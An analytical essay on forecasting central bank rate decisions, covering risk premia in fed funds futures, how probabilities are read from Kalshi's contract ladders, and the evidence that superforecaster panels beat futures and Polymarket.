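Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, sets out the general rule and applies it to Kalshi's contracts on monthly inflation. Let p(c) be the price of a contract that pays if the outcome is above c, and let the levels run from c₁ at the bottom to c_J at the top. Then

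chance of landing between cⱼ and cⱼ₊₁ = p(cⱼ) − p(cⱼ₊₁)

The chance of landing at or below the lowest level is 1 − p(c₁), and the chance of landing above the highest is p(c_J). The average, the spread and the chance of an extreme result all follow from these figures without any assumption about the number of outcomes.

The contracts don't all trade at the same moment, so their prices can be inconsistent. If a weak jobs report sends the contract for "above 4.00%" down to 20 cents, and nobody has traded "above 4.25%" since its price was 22, subtracting the second price from the first gives a chance of minus 2% for the outcome between them. Angelini sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 100%. Diercks and colleagues start from the most likely outcome and work outwards, so an old price at the edge of the ladder doesn't distort the middle. They also tried using the midpoint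 between the best offers to buy and sell instead of the last trade, but this caused new problems with unlikely outcomes, where the two offers can be far apart.

The edges of a ladder are thus its least reliable part, which is a problem for anyone who mainly wants to know about unlikely events. They still contain some information, though. Angelini found that Kalshi's prices for high inflation predicted months of high inflation even when the ladder's average forecast was close to that of economists polled by Reuters. His sample has 46 monthly releases for headline inflation and 39 for core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

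### Why a well-read price may still differ from a forecast

Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $400, and the owner pays $600 for insurance. Dividing $600 by $200,000 gives a 0.3% chance of fire, although everyone involved knows the chance is 0.2%. The owner willingly pays more than the expected loss because the money would come when it was most needed.

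Prices of financial contracts work in the same way. Suppose the chance of a rate cut is 60%, and traders value a dollar 20% more if the cut happens, because cuts tend to come with lay-offs and falling profits. A contract that pays $1 after a cut will sell for

(0.6 × 1.2) / (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.0) = 0.64

or 64 cents. Economists call the 64% a risk-neutral probability, because it would equal the actual chance if traders were indifferent to risk and cared only about their average profit. The four-point difference is the risk premium. A Federal Reserve (2020) staff note makes the same point about interest-rate swaps, another common source of rate forecasts, whose prices equal investors' average expectation only if the premium is zero.

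The premium can push the price in either direction. Diercks and Carl (2019), in *A Simple Macro-Finance Measure of Risk Premia in Fed Funds Futures*, derive a formula for it:

futures rate − expected rate = −Cov(economic activity, interest rate)

If rates usually fall when the economy is weak, the covariance is positive and a futures contract pays off in bad times, like insurance. Buyers therefore accept a price that is slightly too high, which makes the implied rate slightly too low. If rates tend to rise in bad times, as they can when a central bank fights inflation during a slump, the implied rate is too high.

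Particular groups of hedgers can also move prices. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with options on SOFR, the rate on overnight loans backed by US government debt. For late 2025, the options implied that no cut was most likely, while Kalshi, fed funds futures and a New York Fed survey all pointed more towards cuts. Part of the difference arose because SOFR was about six basis points above the fed funds rate. The rest may have come from institutions with large bond holdings. They lose money if rates stay high, so they buy options that pay out if that happens, which raises the apparent probability of high rates. Kalshi's customers are mostly individuals with less to hedge, but its prices are also distorted, for example by a discount for money locked up until the contract settles.

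### How large the premium has been

The best-known measurement of the premium is in Piazzesi and Swanson's *Futures prices as risk-adjusted forecasts of monetary policy* (2008). They compared the rates implied by fed funds futures prices on the last day of each month from October 1988 to December 2005 with the average rates that followed. The implied rates were too high by an average of 2.9 basis points one month ahead, 6.3 two months ahead and 30.7 six months ahead.

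For a quarter-point move, an error of 2.9 basis points changes the implied probability by 2.9/25, or about 12 percentage points. In the example at the start of this section, correcting for it lowers the expected rate from 4.13% to 4.10% and raises the chance of a cut from 80% to 92%. Two months ahead, with a single meeting in between, the correction would be 25 percentage points. Because the error was upward, uncorrected futures understated the chance of cuts and overstated the chance of rises. After 1994 the average errors are smaller, about 2.1 basis points for one month ahead and 4.5 for two.

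Errors were much larger in recessions than these averages suggest. Two months ahead, the implied rate was too high by about 4 basis points in normal times and 26 in recessions, though the second figure is rough because the sample contains only two recessions. Large errors also appeared in early 1995 and autumn 1998, when the economy was slowing and the Fed was cutting rates. Futures prices adjusted slowly at turning points and kept implying high rates just before recessions, after the Fed had already begun to ease. Errors also tended to persist. For forecasts six months ahead, the correlation between one error and the error six months later was 0.49, but it would be near zero if the forecasts were efficient.

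Piazzesi and Swanson think banks were paying for protection. American regulators make large futures traders report their positions and whether they are hedging. These reports show that in eurodollar futures, a closely related market, traders who were not hedging built up large bets on falling rates in late 2000, shortly before the Fed began to cut, and on rising rates from late 1993, before the increases of 1994. They profited at the hedgers' expense. Limits on the size of positions may have kept other traders from competing this profit away. Futures traders may also be least willing to make large bets around recessions, when their jobs are in danger.

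This account is odd because a futures buyer profits in recessions, so the contract works like insurance and should lose money on average. But these buyers made money on average. *Monetary policy expectation errors*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, offers the simpler explanation that investors were wrong. It uses surveys to separate the premium from mistaken expectations and finds that the premium was negligible. Most of the profit came from investors underestimating how far the Fed would cut after rare, severe shocks. Falling share prices predicted these errors, but rising share prices did not predict similar errors about rate rises. This fits the timing in Piazzesi and Swanson's data well. They used "risk premia" to mean any predictable profit and left its cause open.

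When comparing futures with panels, it matters whether the futures' errors come from a risk premium or from traders' mistakes. Panel members aren't hedging, so a premium can't affect their answers, and they would beat futures that contained one without being better forecasters than the traders. If the errors come from mistakes, a panel has to forecast better than the traders to beat the futures, but its members read the same news and could easily make the same mistake about a severe shock.

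### Later estimates

The evidence on the premium since about 2000 is mixed, and several estimates are negative. Diercks and Carl compared futures with a monthly survey of professional forecasters, using the changing relation between economic activity, interest rates and inflation to filter out noise. They found a premium of about one basis point per month of horizon in the early 1990s, which matched a correction that Fed staff had used. From 2000 the premium averaged about minus one basis point per month. Callaghan and Krippner of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand also estimated a negative premium in 2016, and suggested that investors paid extra for futures because the contracts would gain value in a downturn. By these estimates, futures rates were too low, so they overstated cuts and understated rises, and the old staff correction would have increased the error.

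The estimates also vary widely with the method. Diercks and Carl estimated the chance, as of April 2018, that the Fed would raise rates a fourth time that year. Uncorrected futures gave 0%, their own correction gave 35%, and a model by another Fed economist gave 100%. The fourth rise came in December. On 20 December 2018, uncorrected futures gave a 45% chance of one more rise by the following June, Diercks and Carl's correction gave 70%, and the other model gave one certain rise and a 35% chance of a second. The Fed did not raise rates in those six months. The premium implied by the other model and the one implied by the survey had opposite signs in 37% of the months from 1991 to 2018. The Chicago Fed uses a method similar to Diercks and Carl's, also because the simple gap between market rates and surveys is too noisy.

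A better test of any correction is whether it improves forecasts. In Piazzesi and Swanson's data, correcting futures reduced the typical error six months ahead from 66 basis points to 50, but the error one month ahead rose from 11 to 12. Steffensen (2020), in *Predicting the Fed*, found that the usual economic predictors of the premium did no better than uncorrected futures on data not used to fit them. More elaborate methods predicted the errors more accurately, but not well enough for investors to profit reliably. Diercks and Carl's correction improved forecasts at every horizon they tried, from three to nine months, but never by more than 3%. In the same test, Piazzesi and Swanson's correction made forecasts worse.

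The premium may not always be small. *Dynamic Term Structure Models for SOFR Futures* (2021) repeated Piazzesi and Swanson's calculation and found a much smaller premium over the full sample than in more recent data alone. The full sample includes the years after the financial crisis, when the Fed's rate hardly moved and there was little risk to pay for. An average that includes those years could be a poor guide to periods when the Fed changes rates often.

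Comparing futures prices a day apart largely avoids the problem. Piazzesi and Swanson found that the risk premium moves slowly, with the business cycle, so it mostly cancels out. A ten-point jump in FedWatch's chance of a rate cut after a speech is therefore better evidence about expectations than the level before or after the speech.

### Do Kalshi's prices match what happens?

Diercks and colleagues tested whether Kalshi's prices contain a premium by checking the calibration of its whole distributions. For each Fed decision or economic release, they calculated the probability the market had given to results at or below the one that occurred. If the prices match the actual probabilities, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 would mean that the prices exaggerated the chance of high outcomes.

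The test used prices from 28 days before each event and from the day itself. It was based on two statistics, the largest departure from an even spread and the sum of the departures over the whole range. The table gives p-values, the chance of seeing departures at least as large as those observed if the prices were right.

| | 28 days before | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fed decisions | 0.52 and 0.62 | 0.25 and 0.28 |
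| Core inflation | 0.20 and 0.44 | 0.41 and 0.28 |
| Headline inflation | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.06 and 0.04 |
| Unemployment | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.05 and 0.04 |

The test shows no sign of a problem with prices for Fed decisions. For headline inflation and unemployment, low results came up slightly more often than the prices implied, so the prices overstated the chance of bad news. We would expect this if some traders buy protection against inflation and job losses, or if they are too gloomy, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

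The good result for Fed decisions is weaker than it looks, because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year and the data start in 2022. If a market priced the eventual decision at 80% before each of 30 meetings and the real chance was 92%, a bias as large as the one in Piazzesi and Swanson's one-month figures, the decision would turn out as expected about 28 times, not the 24 the prices implied. That gap is only 1.6 standard deviations, so a test would often miss it. A premium that changed sign between the rate rises of 2022–23 and the cuts that followed could also cancel out over the whole period. Kalshi's prices for the Fed are therefore probably close to actual probabilities, but the test could not reliably detect a modest bias.

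### What a premium can explain about panels beating futures

Good Judgment's panel beat futures by 30% in 2024 and 2025, when the Fed cut rates several times and never raised them. A premium that made futures understate cuts would have hurt their accuracy in those years, so it is a plausible explanation for the gap.

For a yes-or-no question, a biased price adds twice the square of the bias to the average Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale. If the true chance of a cut is 92% and futures imply 80%, a calibrated panel scores 0.147 on average and the futures score 0.176, so the panel has 16% less error. If the true chance is 60% and futures imply 48%, the panel's lead is only 6%. With a true chance of 92% and a bias of 25 points, the average from Piazzesi and Swanson's two-month figures, the lead is 46%. A premium as large as the one before 2005 could therefore account for a 30% lead by itself,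 at least on questions whose answers were fairly predictable well in advance.

Whether the premium helped the panel win depends on its size and sign in 2024 and 2025, which no estimate above settles. If it was still negative, as Diercks and Carl found for 2018, futures overstated cuts. That bias would have helped futures while rates were being cut, so the panel would have won despite the premium. The SOFR options suggest that the market understated cuts in late 2025, but that evidence covers one quarter and comes from a different market.

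A premium can't explain much about the last days before a meeting. At one basis point a month, it is about a quarter of a basis point in the final week, or one percentage point of probability. It also has trouble explaining the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings, since banks don't use Polymarket to hedge against changes in borrowing costs. Something else must explain that lead, and it may also explain part of the gap with futures.

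Rising rates provide a better test than more cuts would. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point to fight inflation driven by energy prices, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*. If futures still imply rates that are too high, the error is now in the direction the Fed is moving. Diercks and Carl's formula gives some reason to expect that error, because the implied rate is too high when rates rise while payrolls are falling.

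Suppose the true chance of a rise is 80% and biased futures imply 92%. Each time the rise happens, the futures score 0.013, which is better than the 0.08 of a perfectly calibrated panel. The panel recovers the difference only when the Fed unexpectedly holds, and a run of rises may contain no such meeting. If panels keep their lead through the rises, a premium was probably not the main reason for it. If they lose it, the earlier lead may have come largely from the direction of rates. A few meetings in which the Fed did what everyone expected would be weak evidence for either conclusion.

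## Central bank decisions as a test of panels and markets

Interest-rate decisions probably allow the fairest comparison of panels with markets. The meetings have fixed dates, the outcomes are never in dispute, and superforecasters, futures traders and prediction-market traders all forecast the same events. In published comparisons, superforecasters have beaten futures and Polymarket, and Kalshi has matched or beaten futures, but nobody seems to have compared superforecasters with Kalshi.

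| Comparison | Author | Sample | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and futures | Financial Times, summarised by Good Judgment | Fed decisions, 2024–2025 | Not given | Superforecasters 30% more accurate |
| Superforecasters and Polymarket | Karvetski, of Good Judgment | 25 meetings of four central banks | Every day with both forecasts | Brier score 0.102 against 0.126 |
| Kalshi and futures | Diercks and colleagues, at the Fed and two universities | Fed meetings since 2022 | Eve of the decision | Kalshi's most likely outcome right every time |
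| Kalshi and a New York Fed survey | Diercks and colleagues | Fed meetings since 2022 | Up to 150 days | About equal |

### Superforecasters against futures

The Financial Times began comparing the panel with futures in 2024. Good Judgment quotes the newspaper's journalist Joel Suss as writing that "lay people with a talent for forecasting" had consistently outperformed financial markets on the Fed's next move. Suss updated the comparison in October 2025 and found the panel still ahead, as it had been in 2023 and 2024, according to Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. The newspaper doesn't sell the panel's forecasts, so its result is stronger evidence than the company's own. But Good Judgment's summaries don't include the number of meetings or the average scores. With eight scheduled meetings a year, the 30% figure covers at most 16 of the Fed's decisions.

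Good Judgment's review of 2024, reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, put the panel 22% ahead of futures. Its *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025), written just before that year's last meeting, predicted that a cut would make the panel about twice as accurate as futures for the year. The Fed did cut, to a range of 3.50–3.75% on 10 December 2025 (Good Judgment Open, *What will be the midpoint of the US federal funds target range*, 2026).

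The three figures are consistent if about 70% of the futures' total error fell in 2024. The panel's error, 22% lower than the futures' in 2024 and 50% lower in 2025, would then be 30% lower over both years. That split is plausible, because futures began 2024 pricing in cuts from March and the Fed didn't cut until September. In that case, much of the panel's lead would come from a single mistake by traders about when the cuts would start, which affected several meetings in a row.

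Percentages like these also depend on which score is used as the base. By Karvetski's scores, Polymarket is 24% worse than the panel, but the panel is only 19% better than Polymarket, because the second calculation divides by Polymarket's larger score. "30% more accurate" could mean either kind of percentage.

### Superforecasters against Polymarket

Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. For each day on which both had a forecast, he scored their probabilities of a rise, a hold and a cut on the 0-to-2 scale. When he averaged the scores within each meeting and then across meetings, superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better). When he averaged over all 1,756 days, superforecasters scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159.

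A forecaster who always assigned 77% probability to the right answer and 23% to one other answer would score about 0.102. Assigning 75% to the right answer would score 0.126. The gap between the panel and the market is therefore equivalent to about two and a half percentage points on the right answer, which someone reading one forecast before a meeting would hardly notice.

Beating Polymarket may not be a separate achievement from beating futures. In its December 2025 post, Good Judgment wrote that Polymarket had tracked the futures' odds, including their ups and downs. If Polymarket's traders mostly copy FedWatch, a panel that beats one will usually beat the other, so the second result adds little evidence of skill. Copying would also carry any risk premium in futures over to Polymarket, even though banks don't hedge there.

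The panel's members can look at these prices too. A superforecaster who starts from FedWatch's 80% and moves to 88% after reading the latest speeches improves on the market but also depends on it. None of the comparisons shows how well the panel would forecast a central bank's decisions if nobody traded on them.

### Kalshi against futures and professional forecasters

Diercks and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the interest rate after the meeting. They took the average rate, the median (the rate with half the probability on either side) and the mode (the most likely rate) from Kalshi's ladder of contracts, and compared these with the rate implied by futures on the day of the decision. Errors are in percentage points, so 0.01 is one basis point.

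| Forecast | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Kalshi, average | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Kalshi, median | 0 | 0 |
| Kalshi, mode | 0 | 0 |

Kalshi's median and mode had a perfect record. Their lead over futures is statistically significant at the 5% level but only one basis point. They can match the Fed's decision exactly because they always fall on a quarter point, as the decision does. The futures rate is an average, so it is fairer to compare it with Kalshi's average, which did no better than futures on one measure and slightly worse on the other.

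Diercks and colleagues attribute the difference to the September 2024 meeting, when traders were undecided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi prices gave more weight to the half-point cut, which the Fed chose.

Their table suggests that futures also favored the half-point cut, or came within a few percentage points of favoring it. The root-mean-square error for futures, a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.02 percentage points. Fortune (2026) gives the sample as 2022 to June 2025, a period with 28 scheduled meetings. Over 28 meetings, one miss larger than about 13 basis points would have pushed the figure above 0.02 after rounding. The Fed cut by 50 basis points, so futures must have implied a cut of at least 37. Under the two-outcome rule, that means they gave the half-point cut a chance of at least 47%.

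The September 2024 meeting also can't have produced the statistical significance alone. If futures had missed at that meeting and matched Kalshi at the other 27, the average difference would equal exactly one standard error, however big the miss, and significance at the 5% level requires about two. Small misses at the other meetings must have contributed, and those come largely from comparing an average with a round number.

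A perfect record for the mode is also weak evidence that the probabilities were accurate. The mode would have been correct whether Kalshi's prices had implied a 55% chance of the half-point cut and a 45% chance of the quarter-point cut, or a 99% chance of the half-point cut. But the Brier score would have been 0.41 in the first case and almost zero in the second.

Kalshi's accuracy weeks and months ahead matters more to anyone planning around the Fed. Diercks and colleagues tracked its errors starting 160 days before each meeting. About 60 days out, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than futures. At 150 days, roughly three meetings ahead, its average miss was very close to that of the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations, which about every six weeks asks professional forecasters for the path of rates they think most likely. Kalshi's prices change continuously and cover every outcome,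 so coming this close to the survey is a good result.

When the Fed signalled at the end of July 2024 that it would probably cut rates in September, the year-end rate forecasts from futures and interest-rate swaps fell abruptly, while those from Kalshi and the survey fell more gradually. In early April 2025, Kalshi's forecast for the June meeting fell less than the others did, and the Fed left rates unchanged in June.

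Kalshi's prices can also swing. Before the July 2025 meeting, two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, made remarks in favour of lower rates, and Kalshi's chance of a cut rose to 25%. It fell back after a strong jobs report in early July, and the Fed held rates. Waller and Bowman did vote for a cut, but their remarks were misleading about the committee's decision. Forecasting that decision requires counting votes, and a price that jumps when individual members speak may not reflect the likely count well.

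### March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank

Good Judgment's favourite example of its superforecasters' steadiness is the banking crisis of 2023. Its *Not So Fast* reports that futures prices moved sharply towards no further Fed rate rises, while superforecasters "barely budged" because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop raising rates.

The sequence of events was as follows:

- **7 March:** Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, told Congress that rates might have to rise faster than planned. Futures moved to favour a half-point rise at the meeting of 21–22 March.
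- **10 March:** Silicon Valley Bank failed.
- **12 March:** Regulators closed Signature Bank and guaranteed all deposits at both lenders. The chance of a half-point rise had all but disappeared from futures prices.
- **15 March:** Shares in Credit Suisse collapsed. Futures put roughly even odds on no rise at all.
- **21 March:** Futures again made a quarter-point rise much the likeliest outcome.
- **22 March:** The Fed raised its rate by a quarter point.

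Good Judgment is right that futures swung in the wrong direction. "Off the table" is too strong for the March meeting, since futures implied even odds of a rise. The phrase fits the rest of the year better, because futures also priced in cuts by the end of 2023, whereas the Fed raised rates again in May and July.

The panel's steadiness is harder to check, because Good Judgment's account gives no probabilities for it. *At close of business on 22 March 2023, will the upper limit* (2022), a question on the company's free public site, Good Judgment Open, records the final forecast of 94 members of the public. They gave a rise 81%, a hold 17% and a cut 2%, which scores 0.065. So by the morning of the decision an unselected crowd, like the futures market, correctly thought a rise most likely. Any advantage the panel had would have been in the ten days or so before.

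Some of the steadiness may have come from the question, because Good Judgment Open asked only whether the rate would end up higher, lower or the same. A half-point rise and a quarter-point rise are both "higher", so a forecaster could keep the same answer while the likely size of the rise halved. If traders had read Powell correctly on 7 March, the bank failures did change the Fed's decision. On a question about the size of the rise, barely changing the forecast would have been a mistake.

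The Fed's silence was not much evidence either. Officials don't speak publicly about policy in the days before a meeting, and that blackout began on 11 March, the day after the bank failed. Forecasters would have heard nothing regardless of what the committee was thinking. Powell said at his press conference on 22 March that officials had considered a pause in the run-up to the meeting, so the traders' doubts had some basis.

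A better argument for the panel's view is that central banks dislike surprising investors. Bonomi and Uppal (2024), in *Kites and Quails*, set out a model of this and think it fits the Fed's behaviour in the 2023 crisis. In the model, the central bank wants a rate that suits the economy but also bears part of the cost when investors have bet on a different one. In the simplest version of their assumptions, the chosen rate is

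r = (1 − α)ω + αx

where ω is the rate that suits the economy, x is the rate investors have prepared for, and α is the weight the central bank puts on avoiding surprises. Suppose investors have prepared for a rise of 40 basis points, a bank then fails, and the economy now needs no rise at all. With α at 0.5, the central bank still raises by 20. It reacts less than the news alone would justify, and a forecaster who expects that will rightly move less than the headlines suggest.

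The same formula gives markets another advantage. If traders change their positions before the meeting, x changes, and the central bank moves part of the way towards their new expectation. A futures price that shifts early enough can therefore help bring about the decision it predicts, which a panel's forecast can't do. The model doesn't show which effect was larger in March 2023, and the Fed did raise rates even though the market had been unsure for a week.

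A swing like this affects the scores. Suppose the panel had kept the probability of a rise at 85% while futures spent five days at 50%. Since the Fed did raise rates, the panel would have scored 0.045 on each of those days and futures 0.5. Averaged over the 49 days between the Fed's decisions of 1 February and 22 March, the five days would have given the panel a lead of 0.046, nearly twice its average margin over Polymarket. If the Fed had paused, they would have put the panel 0.096 behind.

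### September 2025, with the panel at 100%

The Fed left its rate unchanged on 30 July 2025. On 1 August a weak jobs report, with large downward revisions to earlier months, made a cut in September much more likely. Powell hinted at one in his Jackson Hole speech on 22 August. On 5 September the government reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and on 17 September the Fed cut by a quarter point.

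Futures prices at one point implied a 75% chance of the quarter-point cut. According to Good Judgment's account of a Financial Times test that also included an AI forecaster, the panel's forecast then held at 100% while the market's stayed in the low 90s.

The panel gains very little here by forecasting the correct outcome at 100%. Against a market at 92%, it gains 0.0128 a day. Over the last week of a 49-day wait, that adds 0.002 to its average lead for the meeting, one twenty-fifth of the gain in the March 2023 illustration. In August, the panel would have gained 0.105 a day if it had stood at 90% when futures implied 75%. A lead of 0.024 per meeting therefore has to come from weeks when the outcome was still uncertain.

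The missing eight percentage points equal only two basis points in the futures rate, which a premium or a drift in the overnight rate could explain. FedWatch may instead have assigned them to a half-point cut, in which case futures implied as high a probability of a cut as the panel did. Good Judgment doesn't report how FedWatch assigned them.

Prediction market prices also stop short of 100% because traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for strong favourites. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* describes work by researchers at the Centre for Economic Policy Research, who found this favourite–longshot bias in Kalshi's economic, political and entertainment contracts, in both busy and quiet markets. A panel with no particular knowledge of central banks would beat prices with this bias if it simply raised the probability of every strong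 favourite by a few points.

### How much 25 meetings can show

Karvetski's averages imply total Brier scores over the 25 meetings of 2.55 for superforecasters and 3.15 for Polymarket. The superforecasters' lead is therefore 0.60 points, while a single meeting can add up to 2 points to a forecaster's total.

If the panel gives the expected outcome probability p, the market gives it q, and both put the rest on one alternative, the panel's Brier score is better than the market's by 2[(1 − q)² − (1 − p)²] when the expected outcome happens and worse by 2(p² − q²) when it doesn't. These add up to 4(p − q), so one surprise in place of an expected outcome changes the difference between their total scores by four times the gap between the two forecasts.

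| Panel | Market | Panel's gain if the expected outcome happens | Panel's loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 0.013 | 0.307 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.024 | 0.256 |
| 85% | 75% | 0.080 | 0.320 |

If a panel put 100% on the wrong outcome while the market put 92% on it, the panel would lose about 0.31, half of its lead, and two such errors would eliminate the lead. This assumes that both forecasts stayed at those levels the whole time the question was open. A panel that reached 100% only in the last week of a 70-day question would lose about 0.03. The more realistic danger, shown in the table's last row, is that a panel stays ten points more confident than the market for weeks and the central bank then does something else.

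Luck could easily produce part of the lead. If the panel gives the expected decision 100% and the market gives it 92%, the two forecasts are equally good when 4% of meetings bring a surprise. At that rate, 25 independent meetings would pass without a surprise 36% of the time, and the panel would then score better at every meeting, though its total lead would be only 0.32. If the panel gives 95% and the market 88%, a run without surprises produces a lead of 0.60, but such a run would happen only about 11% of the time if the two forecasts were equally good. It is therefore hard, though not impossible, to explain the whole lead as overconfidence that happened to meet no surprises.

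A standard significance test needs each meeting's score, and Karvetski reports only averages. The average lead of 0.024 over 25 meetings would be at least twice its standard error only if the lead's standard deviation across meetings were 0.06 or less. A single meeting with a gap of 0.3 in either direction would be enough to exceed that. The lead might come from many small gains, which would be fairly convincing, or from two meetings where Polymarket was badly wrong. The panel was ahead on 76% of days, but that doesn't show which is the case.

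The overlap between meetings weakens the evidence further, since a forecaster who correctly expected slow cuts from the Fed probably expected them in Frankfurt and London too. With n meetings and an average correlation of ρ between their differences, the evidence is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent meetings. If ρ is 0.05, the 25 meetings are worth 11. If it is 0.1, they are worth 7. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ, but zero seems unlikely.

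The sample also leaves out many meetings. The four banks hold about 32 scheduled meetings a year, but the sample has only 25, going back to March 2024. Polymarket had forecasts for the Fed's meetings of March and June 2024, for example, but none for the one that ended on 1 May. Karvetski used every meeting and day that both sources covered, so he didn't choose favourable cases. But if Polymarket tended to list meetings that traders found interesting, the sample has too many with uncertain outcomes, where there is more error to reduce. Adding ten predictable meetings on which both sources scored the same would cut the average lead from 0.024 to 0.017.

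The Financial Times results add some support for the panel's advantage because they come from outside the company and cover three years. But if the panel and futures were equally good, the panel would still win three years running one time in eight. These wins also overlap with Karvetski's sample, so they aren't fully separate evidence. A small real advantage for the panel seems more likely than not, but an advantage as large as 30% seems much less certain.

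### The 2026 meetings

Neither the Financial Times nor Good Judgment appears to have published a score for the panel on the 2026 meetings, although Good Judgment has compared the panel with Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races. The year would make a good test because the Fed changed direction, holding its rate in June and July under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, and raising it in September. Market odds of that rise moved a lot over the summer. The scores below use the 0-to-2 scale and treat a hold as the only alternative to a rise.

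| Date in 2026 | Odds of a September rise | Brier score after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 28% | 1.04 |
| 31 July | 56% | 0.39 |
| 28 August, before Warsh's speech | 31% | 0.95 |
| 28 August, after it | 52% | 0.46 |
| 11 September | 85% | 0.05 |

The July and August odds come from Interactive Brokers' commentaries, beginning with *July Fed Hike Probability Going For $0.11, September at $0.28* (Torres, 2026). Torres wrote on 31 July that investors were unsure whether Warsh would act on his promises, since he had twice left rates unchanged. Torres reported the jump on the day of the Jackson Hole speech, in which Warsh stressed his commitment to bringing inflation down. For September, *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting* (Duprey, 2026) put the odds at more than 85% on the day new inflation data came out.

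A forecaster who said 50% all summer would have scored 0.5, which is better than the market did on two of the five readings. The market's odds fell by 25 points between the end of July and late August, then recovered most of that in a morning. This looks like the noise that Good Judgment claims its panel avoids. A panel that stayed near 50% would have scored well, but one that trusted Warsh's record over his words might have stayed near 30% and done badly. Without the panel's forecasts, we can conclude only that there was room to beat the market.

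The Fed's meeting of 8–9 December 2026 is another case. Its range had stayed at 3.75–4% since September. *Prediction Market Puts Odds of Another 2026 Fed Rate Increase at 76%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a prediction contract on a further rise in 2026 went from 65% on a Saturday in November to 76% the next day, while the futures exchange was closed. By 4 December, EconoTimes reported, the rise was at 95% on Kalshi. Any lead the panel gained would have come mostly in November, since there is little room to improve on a market at 95%.

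### The missing test against Kalshi

The panel and Kalshi have each been compared with futures, but the evidence so far doesn't show how they compare with each other. Diercks and colleagues measured errors in the level of the rate, mostly at or near the decision, for meetings from 2022. Good Judgment and the Financial Times compared probabilities, and the panel's advantage probably comes from the weeks before the decision. A forecast can have a smaller error in the rate and still have a worse Brier score. Kalshi's average did about as well as futures on the eve of the decision, when nearly every source is right, so that result doesn't show whether it would have matched the panel a month earlier.

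A direct test would be simple to run. At the same hour each day, the organiser would record the panel's forecast and combine the prices on Kalshi's ladder of contracts into probabilities of a rise, a hold and a cut. Each meeting would get one score at each of several fixed horizons, such as 60, 30, 7 and 1 days. Publishing the scores for every meeting would let outsiders see whether one or two decisions account for the result. Recording the panel's forecasts before its members saw that day's prices would show how much of the panel's accuracy comes from the market.

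Time is the main obstacle. If the true lead over Polymarket averages 0.024 per meeting and varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test at the 5% level would need about 136 independent meetings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The four central banks together would take more than four years to hold that many meetings, and the Fed alone would take 17.

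## Why thin trading and scarce attention weaken prices

A risk premium is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket. Other explanations concern the number of traders and their incentives. If few people trade a contract, its price may be out of date or easy to move. If traders must tie up money for months, they will want compensation, which distorts the price. And if correcting the price earns less than the research costs, nobody will do the research. These problems can occur separately, and each needs a different remedy.

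### Stale prices and cheap pushes

Kalshi and Polymarket run order books. A trader posts an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and a trade happens when someone accepts it. Suppose the last trade in a thinly traded contract was at 30 cents. The best offer to buy is now 22 cents, and the best offer to sell is 41 cents. News then raises the chance of the event to 40%. Traders who put the chance at 40% won't buy at 41 cents or sell at 22, so nobody trades and the last traded price stays at 30 cents.

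A trader can also move the price of the same contract with little money. If 200 contracts are for sale at 41 cents and the next offer is at 55, buying all 200 and one more at 55 costs $82.55 and raises the last traded price from 30 to 55 cents.

People hesitate to post offers because whoever accepts one may know more than they do. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that informed trading moved prices more in markets tied to a single name than in broad ones. Traders probably face the same risk on policy-decision questions, where a few officials and their staff may know the answer before the public does.

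Offers are also sparse on unlikely events. Dubach found in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that for Polymarket contracts under 10 cents, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is 13–18% of the price. A trader who buys and later sells loses that much of the stake, so small errors in these prices aren't worth correcting.

Prices become harder to move as trading grows. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites measurements of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market in which the effect of a given order on the price fell more than tenfold as the election approached.

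### Money tied up until the contract pays

The buyer of an event contract pays in full and receives nothing until the exchange settles it. Suppose a safe deposit pays 5% a year, and a contract pays $1 if an event that everyone knows to be impossible happens within three years. A bet against the event will certainly pay $1 in three years, but 86.4 cents in the deposit would also grow to $1 by then (0.864 × 1.05³ ≈ 1). Nobody has a reason to pay more than 86.4 cents for the bet, so the contract on the impossible event can stay near 14 cents.

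Tying up traders' money until a market resolves pushes prices towards 50%, because betting against an unlikely event takes more money than betting on it. If the true chance is 20% and the price is 18 cents, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If the price is 22 cents, someone betting against the event expects to make 2 cents on 78, or 2.6%. The wait may put traders off only the second trade, in which case they correct the low price but not the high one.

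Maresca (2026) reviews the earlier evidence in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* The main study, by Page and Clemen in 2013, covered 1,787 markets on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly well calibrated near settlement but wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events.

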